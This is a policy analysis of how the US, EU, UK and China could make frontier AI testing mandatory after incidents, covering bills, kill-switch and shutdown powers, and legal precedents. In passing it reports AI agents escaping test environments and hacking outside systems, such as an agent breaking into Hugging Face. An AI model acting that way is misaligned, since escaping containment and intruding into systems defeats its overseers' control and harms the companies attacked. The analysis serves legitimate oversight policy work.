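Congress could make the clause binding at once because manufacturers did the testing and officials only had to read the results. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the government objected or extended the deadline, which could be no later than 180 days after filing. An AI law could also start quickly if it relied on developers' own tests, but it would carry the same risk that an overworked office would let a dangerous product through by missing a deadline.

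From 1960, the FDA used its power of delay to keep thalidomide off the American market while the drug was causing severe birth defects elsewhere. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete. After the scandal, in 1962, Congress also required manufacturers to show that their drugs worked.

### Electricity standards after the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. Overgrown trees had touched power lines, and a software fault had disabled the alarms in a control room. NERC already had reliability standards on these matters, but they were voluntary. In April 2004 a joint American and Canadian investigation made mandatory standards its first recommendation.

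A bill to make the standards mandatory had existed for years, and the Senate had passed one version in 2000. But after the blackout, its supporters left it inside a large energy bill, which a Senate filibuster blocked in November 2003. Much of that fight was over whether to protect makers of a petrol additive from lawsuits over polluted water, an issue unrelated to the grid. President George W. Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 8 August 2005, almost two years after the blackout.

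That Act required FERC to certify an expert body to write the standards, and FERC chose NERC in July 2006. NERC had rewritten its old voluntary policies as a single set of standards in early 2005, before the Act passed, and submitted an expanded set in April 2006. On 16 March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 proposed standards, and they became binding on 18 June.

FERC ordered NERC to improve 56 of the 83 standards but made them mandatory without waiting for the improvements. Utilities had to obey some imperfect rules, but they also faced fines of up to $1 million a day much sooner than if the standards had been written from scratch. AI has fewer standards that are ready to adopt.

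| Interval | 1938 drug law | Electricity standards |
|---|---|---|
| Incident to binding text | 257 days | Almost two years to the statute, and three years and seven months to the approved standards |
| Binding text to required compliance | Same day, for new drugs | 94 days from approval, or 22 months from the statute |
| Temporary measure to permanent rule | No temporary measure | No temporary measure |
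| Time until expiry or annulment | Still in force after 88 years, with amendments | Statute still in force after 21 years |

If an AI law tells an agency to develop the tests, the later electricity dates are the better comparison. Even if Congress passed such a law quickly, developers might have nothing to comply with for two years.

### The AI bills of 2026

The oldest of the main bills predates the summer's incidents. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that any developer above a stated level of computing power would have to take part before releasing a model. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators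 pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, citing AI agents that had broken into public websites. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier-model provisions out of GAAIA and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, noted that this had taken only seven weeks. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places greater duties on larger developers.

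The heaviest duty falls on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to examine its safety framework, risk monitoring and protections. These private assessors would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and report at least every six months. Their reviews would also cover models used only inside the company, which the June executive order leaves out.

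*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets a slow timetable. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. Even if Commerce granted that licence on the day it finished the rules, a developer could wait until about 18 months after the law passed to hire an assessor, and the first report might take another six months.

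The standard would also be difficult for assessors to apply. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines protection as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent assessors could easily disagree about how to weigh better software against a small chance of mass death.

Also on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Homeland Security secretary order them to do so, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch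 under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports maximum fines of $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order.

OpenAI's containment failure had become news the week before. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a drafting date of 13 July, so Lieu had probably written most of the bill before he knew of the failure. As in 1937, an incident drew attention to work already under way.

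Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating another bill. It would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. They had published no text by mid-September. That month, opponents also blocked a separate bill that would have given the government 45 days of access, compared with a maximum of 30 days in the June order.

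Two stronger proposals followed in early December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan also revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that none of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have displaced state duties on audits, transparency and incident reports.

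| Proposal | Who examines the model | When | Could officials stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Before release | Yes, if the developer has not taken part |
| GAAIA draft | Licensed private auditors | Regularly | No clear power |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private assessors, for the largest developers | At least every six months | Yes, by emergency order |
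| AI Kill Switch Act | Main duty is a shutdown mechanism | Not tied to a release | Yes, by Homeland Security order |
| Senate draft | Undecided in September | Undecided in September | Yes, with court review |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external use | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | Yes, release needs approval |

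The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the SAFE draft come closest to what most people mean by mandatory government testing. The July FRONTIER Act is closer to compulsory auditing, because assessors could judge a company's precautions adequate without running any particular test on a new model. The SAFE draft goes furthest because it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities, and so in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

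Most of the SAFE draft would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. Officials could therefore halt a model long before they had the routine tests that would help them decide when to do so. Hashim and colleagues called the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem.

### Why Congress had not passed a bill

President Trump opposed new restrictions. In September he called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. The moratorium argument did not apply to the main bills, since none of them was a general moratorium.

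Supporters also disagreed about overriding state laws. Obernolte had wanted a federal law that would largely replace them, while Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding the states with a weak federal standard. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to advance. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to work on child safety instead.

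With the House about to leave for six weeks, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the elections was "essentially shut". LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee that month.

Solender observed that major bipartisan laws now most often follow crises, and cited the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun-safety laws of 2021 and 2022. The gun law supports his point best, because President Biden signed it about a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The other two had longer and more complicated origins. The reported AI containment failures of summer 2026 involved break-ins rather than deaths, and the president disputed that there was an emergency.

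Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Every bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. They can keep the text and existing sponsors, but the committees have to start again. A bill also needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoes it.

Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto favours light regulation. This is plausible for the next two years, unless another incident changes the president's mind. Meanwhile, the White House has asked for some of the same things without a law. Its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as the signatories of the Joint Commitment had promised to do. That is much faster than the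 FRONTIER timetable, but the Force has no statutory power to fine a company that misses the date.

Four months is too soon to conclude that Congress has failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents by 6 August 2026. If Congress moved as quickly from that date as it did on the 1938 drug law, it would enact an AI law around 20 April 2027. At the pace of the electricity case, it would pass one in summer 2028, and the first standards would bind companies in June 2030.

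### California's SB 53

State legislatures had moved earlier, without waiting for a disaster. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024 and then convened experts to advise on a replacement. He signed the replacement, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect 94 days later, on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 does not require third-party testing of AI models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, along with information about each new frontier model. Developers must also report certain serious incidents to the state, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving officials some ways to check their claims. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for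 better rules, because legislators who act early may write ineffective rules into law and those who wait may leave people exposed.

California could move quickly because it required so little of companies. Bullock reports that xAI complied by publishing a bare and general framework, and he sees no realistic way for the state to make the company provide as much detail as its competitors do. A federal agency with rulemaking power could set a minimum standard.

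SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A developer has to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model that escapes a test and breaks into another company's database may not count. Trahan's office lists loss of control among the reportable incidents in the July FRONTIER Act without mentioning injury, which suggests a wider duty to report.

SB 53 was nonetheless useful to other legislators. New York and Illinois adopted similar laws, and Bullock found that GAAIA copied some of California's provisions almost word for word. California had written rules that Congress, a more powerful body, could adopt and enforce, as NERC had done for FERC.

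### Designing a standby statute

Congress could also pass a standby testing power for use after something goes wrong. Legislators would agree on the procedure and its limits in advance, and officials could use the power only when a stated condition is met. Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act is a good starting point, though it deals with stopping models rather than testing them.

The trigger in Section 8 is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets the scale of a catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That is a sensible threshold for halting a product, but testing should begin earlier, because tests help officials find out whether such a risk exists. A standby law could require tests after a model enters an outside system without permission or escapes its developer's control, and keep the higher threshold for a ban. It should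 explicitly cover escapes during tests, since that was how the summer's incidents happened.

The July bill lets the Commerce Secretary make the final decision after consulting a new under secretary for AI security, whose agreement is not required. Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security as the agency. Trahan preferred Commerce because the public could see its work, rather than having it "buried inside the national security apparatus". A standby law could go further and require CAISI to certify the technical facts before the Secretary signs an order.

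Section 8 requires the Secretary, before making a final finding, to apply any relevant methods that Commerce has already published. A Secretary can avoid this requirement by publishing no methods. Congress could close the loophole by requiring CAISI to maintain a list of approved tests, take comments on the list between incidents, and keep the test tasks secret. An order could then adopt a test from the list without another round of notice and comment.

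**Time limits and disclosure.** A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Each order would have to describe the danger, set a timetable and explain what would end the restrictions, and Congress would receive a copy. Anthropic and its customers had none of these protections in June, when Commerce cut off their access to Fable 5. A public summary with dangerous details removed would be a useful addition.

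The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then seek review in the federal courts in Washington. The law should also require the judge to rule before the testing period ends.

Section 8 does not appear to limit the number of renewals. Congress could set a final date after which the order lapses unless a new law extends it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel an executive action by a vote of one chamber. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Without a final date, the order may therefore last as long as the president likes. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

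An illustrative timetable might look like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A developer has good reason to believe that its model broke into an outside system |
| 3 | It reports the incident, as the FRONTIER Act would require within 72 hours |
| 10 | Commerce publishes its finding and orders developers of similar models to submit them |
| 15 | Developers supply the models, and testing begins |
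| 25 | A judge decides any request to suspend the order |
| 45 | Testing ends |
| 100 | The order expires unless Commerce makes a fresh finding |
| 190 | A renewed order expires unless Congress extends it |

The order would take about ten days less than TSA's first pipeline directive took after the Colonial attack, but the timetable works only if the testers are already in place. Testing five models submitted together would take 40 people, at eight per test, which is most of the staff CAISI's current budget could pay for. Bullock argues that the government cannot build this expertise in days or even months, so Congress would have to pay for it well before the trigger.

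### The dangers of emergency laws

A president could abuse a standby power by using a minor incident as a pretext to punish a company. A federal judge found that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was retaliation, so the risk is more than theoretical. Requiring tests of every comparable model would make it harder to single out a critic.

The July FRONTIER Act should be compared with what officials do without such a law, as in Commerce's June letter to Anthropic. The Act would make section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would be a real limit, though Commerce might try to avoid it by citing another danger, such as foreign espionage.

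Fixed thresholds are harder to defend because developers may learn to build dangerous models with less computing. The July FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise its computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but gives it no similar power to lower them, so such models would fall outside the Act until Congress amended it. A standby law should let the agency raise or lower the threshold based on models' measured ability, within limits set by Congress.

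Legislators may also write a law in panic and then leave it in place. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress had put expiry dates on 16 of its surveillance provisions, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A required vote gives legislators a chance to reconsider, but they may approve the extension without doing so. But Congress also let much of the Defense Production Act lapse in late 2025, and an AI testing order could end the same way while the danger continued. A guaranteed vote by a fixed date, protected from filibuster, would at least keep the tests from ending because Congress neglected to vote.

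Waiting for calm also has a drawback, since Congress seldom passes major laws without pressure. The sulfanilamide case suggests a workable compromise, in which committees settle the definitions, court procedures and funding beforehand and finish the bill when an incident creates the votes. Supporters of an AI testing power would also do well to keep it separate from the dispute over state law. The electricity bill had broad support in 2003, but it was tied to a dispute over a petrol additive and took two more years to pass.

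## Escalation powers in the EU, the UK, China and India

When models began escaping from tests in mid-2026, the EU and China already imposed binding duties on AI developers, while Britain and India relied mostly on agreements and guidance. All four governments could require more of developers after an incident. The times below are estimated from past cases or from the formal steps involved, because none of the four had yet ordered new tests of a frontier model after an incident.

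| Instrument | Who decides | Likely time | Could it bring about a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU information request | AI Office | Weeks | No, but it can obtain existing results |
| EU model evaluation | AI Office | Weeks to months | Yes |
| EU restriction or recall | European Commission | Months | It can remove a model from the market |
| EU common rules | Commission and member states | Several months at least | Yes, by detailing existing duties |
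| UK commencement regulations | A minister | Days to weeks | Only if Parliament has already passed a testing duty |
| New UK Act | Parliament | One day to several years | Yes |
| Chinese departmental rule | One or more ministries | Three months to a year | Yes |
| Chinese mandatory standard | National standards authorities | About a year | Yes |
| Amended Indian IT rules | IT ministry | About four months | Doubtful under the present statute |
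| Indian blocking order | IT ministry | Hours to weeks | No, but it can cut off a service |

### The EU code and the duties behind it

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The heaviest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers run or commission these tests themselves, and no official has to examine a model before release.

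The Act leaves out most of the detail, such as how thorough an evaluation should be. A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies it. Developers that sign the code promise to write a safety framework, set risk levels based on what their models can do, and send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each new model before it goes on sale. The code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares the code with Chinese rules.

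A company may refuse to sign the code, but it must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show another way of doing so. Meta refused, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for information. Unlike the code, the American Joint Commitment is not backed by binding duties.

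### Turning the code into common rules

The Act originally gave the Commission two ways to go beyond a voluntary code. It could approve the code by an implementing act, giving it "general validity within the Union" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 117*), or write its own common rules.

The EU removed the first option in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act. According to the final text (Council of the European Union, 2026), a formal act to approve codes is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and do not give companies a presumption that they comply. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers can rely on a code that passes.

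The second option, adopting common rules, remains available to the Commission under the amended Article 56 if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. The code was ready in time and the Commission judged it adequate that August, so the Commission would have to find fault with the code before replacing it. An incident could provide the reason, for instance by revealing that the code's precautions for test environments were too weak. But the companies that had signed the code would then learn that it was no longer good enough, after the Commission had told them to rely on it.

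Common rules have to pass what EU law calls the examination procedure:

1. The Commission drafts the rules and normally publishes them for four weeks of comments.
2. It sends the draft to a committee of officials from the member states, usually at least 14 days before they meet.
3. The committee votes. Approval takes 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population.
4. The Commission adopts the rules if the committee approves them. A vote against normally blocks them, unless an appeal committee decides otherwise.

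These steps take about six weeks if nothing goes wrong, and drafting the rules would take much longer. The AI Act does not let the Commission adopt urgent measures first and consult the committee afterwards, as some other EU laws do. The Commission could not use Article 56 to produce binding rules as quickly as TSA, which did so for pipelines within three weeks.

Common rules also could not create new duties, because Article 56 limits them to implementing those in Articles 53 and 55. They could specify which hacking tests count as an adequate evaluation. A rule barring developers from releasing a model until officials have tested it would go further than Article 55, and a court might well annul it.

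### Harmonised standards and common specifications

Article 40 provides another way to add technical detail. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write a standard, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then "harmonised", and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A company can ignore the standard if it can prove that it complies in another way, whereas American incorporation by reference makes a document compulsory.

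If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead. The European Commission's *Article 41* requires that the Commission first request a standard and that the bodies then refuse, miss the deadline, or produce something that does not meet the request or neglects fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in place or expected within a reasonable period. The specifications go through the examination procedure, and the Commission must repeal them once a harmonised standard covers the same requirements. Companies that depart from the specifications must justify an alternative that is at least equivalent.

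With so many conditions, Article 41 is suited to replacing a standard that never arrives. It would be a poor emergency power.

The standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, show how slow this can be. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. In July 2026, shortly before the duties for many of these systems were due to apply, the EU postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the European Union gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

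The EU gave companies whose generative systems were already on sale four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to AI-made content. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026. The amendment took about eight months from the Commission's proposal, which is fast for the EU, but it mainly gave companies more time.

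The amendment also put the AI Office in charge of some compulsory testing before sale. The original Act already required an outside assessment of certain high-risk systems. The Office is now responsible for this assessment when a developer builds the system on its own general-purpose model, and must have accredited private bodies do the work at the developer's expense. Because AI in regulated products is excluded, the requirement applies mainly to biometric systems, such as face recognition, and does not cover a chatbot that is good at hacking.

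### Demanding information, testing a model and withdrawing it

For a frontier model, the Commission's most useful emergency powers are in Articles 91 to 93.

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents and information from a developer, including the results of tests the developer has already run. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its panel of scientists. It can request access through the developer's online interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. The US government has no comparable power over an American developer.

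The third step is to change the product. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can "request" action from a developer, and a developer that ignores a request can be fined. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The text does not expressly require an evaluation before this second kind of request, but a cautious Commission would still want one, because the developer could challenge a recall in the EU's courts.

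Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. This would produce a formal decision that a court could review, whereas Anthropic's promises to Commerce in June remained voluntary in form.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that this would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 of the Act applies the same limit to companies that withhold information or access, although Christoph gives a limit of 1 per cent for them.

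According to Christoph, the closest precedent is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He leaves open whether the AI Office will move at the same pace. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, but fined nobody in the first year. It first fined X in December 2025, almost two years after opening the proceedings. A developer facing a recall would have to respond much sooner, though the fine for refusing might take just as long.

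### Enforcement since August 2026

On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their hacking incidents, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission announced the start of enforcement in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), along with a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a panel of 60 independent scientists.

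The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to a lawyer who represents developers before it (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That was 18 days after the last of the summer's three developers had disclosed an incident, about as fast as TSA's first directive. The comparison makes the EU look slightly faster than it was, because the requests were not only a response to the incidents. They also covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office had sent them to dozens of companies by 1 September (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)).

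The AI Office labelled each document a "simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely, but not for leaving it unanswered. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, so a developer that doesn't answer could be fined despite the label.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. Regnier also called the Act "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because the EU had just postponed its high-risk rules.

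In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests to developers dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had written to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Insufficient information is also a ground for an evaluation under Article 92, so the Office could then have opened one. No evaluation, fine or recall had been reported by early December.

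Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. In June it had more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 worked in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

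Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the more basic question of whether the Act applies at all to a model that escapes from a test. In one of the incidents, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The developers' best argument comes from Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion seems to cover a laboratory test in which a model breaks into another company's systems months before release.

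The Commission has two possible replies. The first is that an attack on a real company counts as "testing in real world conditions", which the exclusion does not cover. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, so it fits an accident poorly. The second reply is better, but it requires that the model, or an earlier version of it, was already on sale in Europe. Its developer then has a continuing duty to assess risks and report serious incidents, and an escape is good evidence about both.

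OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to a headline linked by Euractiv. This does not settle what the law requires, since a company may report an incident as a precaution. But if the developers are right, the EU has the same gap as the June US executive order, whose access period depends on a planned release. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act again to close it, because the Commission cannot change the Act's scope through an implementing act.

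### How British ministers bring a law into force

Britain has no AI Act, but its constitution lets a government with a majority legislate very quickly. Parliament often passes an Act in outline and lets ministers fill in the detail through regulations (secondary legislation). Some regulations need approval from both Houses before they take effect. Others take effect unless either House rejects them, usually within 40 days.

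Some UK Acts let a minister make emergency regulations that take effect immediately but lapse unless Parliament approves them within a few weeks. The first Covid-19 lockdown in England became law this way on 26 March 2020, three days after the prime minister announced it. The power came from a 1984 public health Act, which Parliament had amended in 2008 to deal with epidemics.

Commencement regulations are a simpler kind of secondary legislation. An Act may contain sections that do not take effect until a minister chooses a start date. The minister signs a short instrument naming the sections and the date, and Parliament normally does not vote on it.

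Ministers used this power after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. The Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 already contained an offence of creating such an image of an adult without consent, or asking for one, but ministers had not yet brought that section into force. On 12 January the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told the House of Commons that they would do so. The offence took effect in early February, less than four weeks later.

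The case shows that a minister can escalate quickly through commencement, but can do little with that power alone. The new offence applied to people who made or requested the images. It did not require xAI to test or change Grok, because Parliament had not written that duty. Ofcom, the communications regulator, put more immediate pressure on the company by opening an investigation into X under a different law, the Online Safety Act, on the day of Kendall's statement. X announced new limits on Grok's image editing within days, before the offence was in force.

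The EU responded to the same kind of abuse with new legislation, the Digital Omnibus. According to the Council of the European Union, it banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and required providers of other systems to take "reasonable and adequate" precautions. The legislation took about six months longer than Kendall's announcement, but it put a duty on the companies that supply the technology.

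Britain could prepare for an AI incident by passing a law now that requires testing and letting ministers decide when it takes effect. This would resemble a standby statute, except that ministers could bring it into force at any time unless Parliament set a condition. They could also leave it out of force, as they did with the image offence for seven months. In a 1995 case brought by the Fire Brigades Union, Britain's highest court held that ministers must keep considering whether to bring a law into force, but that judges would not order them to do it.

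### AISI's legal position and the missing bill

No Act of Parliament gives AISI the power to demand access to a model. AISI is part of the government's technology department, and its access depends on what developers agree to. Ministers cannot create this power through regulations, because no Act authorises regulations on testing frontier models.

The nearest substitute is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The definition includes disruption to energy, money, communications and health services, so it could cover a severe cyberattack by an AI model. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or within seven days if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers must show that existing law is inadequate. They did not make such regulations even during the pandemic, and doing so would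 be hard to justify for an incident like those of summer 2026, which did limited damage.

Parliament can also pass an ordinary Act in a single day. On Saturday 12 April 2025, it passed a law that let ministers give orders to steel companies, because the owner of Britain's last blast furnaces seemed about to close them. A British AI testing law could therefore come much faster than an American one if the government wanted it. A law passed that quickly might be badly written, since members would have only hours to read it.

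The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models before it won the 2024 election, but its government had not introduced a bill by December 2026. A parliamentary committee called for one that September. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter (December 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

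Practical reasons support that order. Nearly all the developers AISI most wants to examine are American, and a strict British law might lead them to delay releases in Britain. AISI's brief loss of access in September, at Washington's request, also showed that a legal duty might conflict with an ally's wishes. Shared rules would reduce both problems.

But international principles would not oblige a company to hand over a model. Britain would still need an Act to make them enforceable at home, and negotiations could easily last through 2027. Parliament could pass a short Act in the meantime that gives AISI a right of access and lets ministers add the details by regulation once other countries have agreed on them. That would not prevent an international agreement, and it would give ministers some power to use if an incident happened before one was reached.

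### China's rules and standards

Chinese regulators have less need to make voluntary testing mandatory, because developers already have to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. This requirement comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI, a departmental rule, which is the Chinese counterpart of an agency regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023 and issued the final rule with six other bodies in July. The rule took effect in August, about four months after the draft. A departmental rule needs a basis in a higher law, but Chinese courts cannot annul one, so developers have much less chance of stopping it than they would in the United States.

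The assessments cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to Zhang and colleagues, a provider has to show, among other things, respect for "core socialist values", fair commercial conduct, protection of individual rights and adequate reliability. They conclude that the rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security, not catastrophic risks. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover a dangerous model in internal testing, which may also be the case in Europe.

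China's national standards supply the technical detail. A code beginning with "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which companies may decline to follow, while "GB" alone marks a mandatory one. The main standard for testing generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, is only recommended. It covers 31 categories of risk and sets numerical pass marks, such as requiring a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it is supposed to refuse. Regulators can use such a standard to decide whether a service has passed its assessment, which gives companies seeking approval a strong reason to follow it. A recommended standard can therefore become nearly compulsory in practice.

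The rules on labelling AI-made content went through the full sequence from advice to law:

1. A departmental rule on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023, required labels on some AI-made content but gave little technical detail.
2. In August 2023 the national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published a non-binding guide on how to label content.
3. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft of a more detailed labelling rule in September 2024.
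4. In March 2025 it issued the final rule with three other authorities, together with a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025.
5. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. Services had to add visible labels for users and hidden labels in the file's data.

Labelling became a binding duty about a year after the draft and two years after the technical guide. The rule stated who had to add labels, and the standard stated how. Chinese officials could do the same for dangerous abilities by making a hacking or biology test a mandatory standard and requiring it in a new rule.

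Chinese regulators have voluntary documents to build on. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to assess the safety of their models before release. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that a model should not cross. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require catastrophic-risk evaluations and make frontier developers maintain similar safety frameworks.

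### Emergency powers in China

China's Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. The 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. The plan directs officials to watch for AI incidents, but it does not set out a test or require anyone to submit a model.

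In September 2025, TC260 issued more specific emergency guidelines for generative AI. They sort incidents into ten types and four severity levels, and advise companies on what to do at each stage. Zhang and colleagues describe them as China's first attempt at a structured emergency plan for generative AI. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators could make them so through a departmental rule, as they did with labelling. In a crisis, regulators might instead tell companies directly what to do, since they can already refuse or withdraw approval for a public service.

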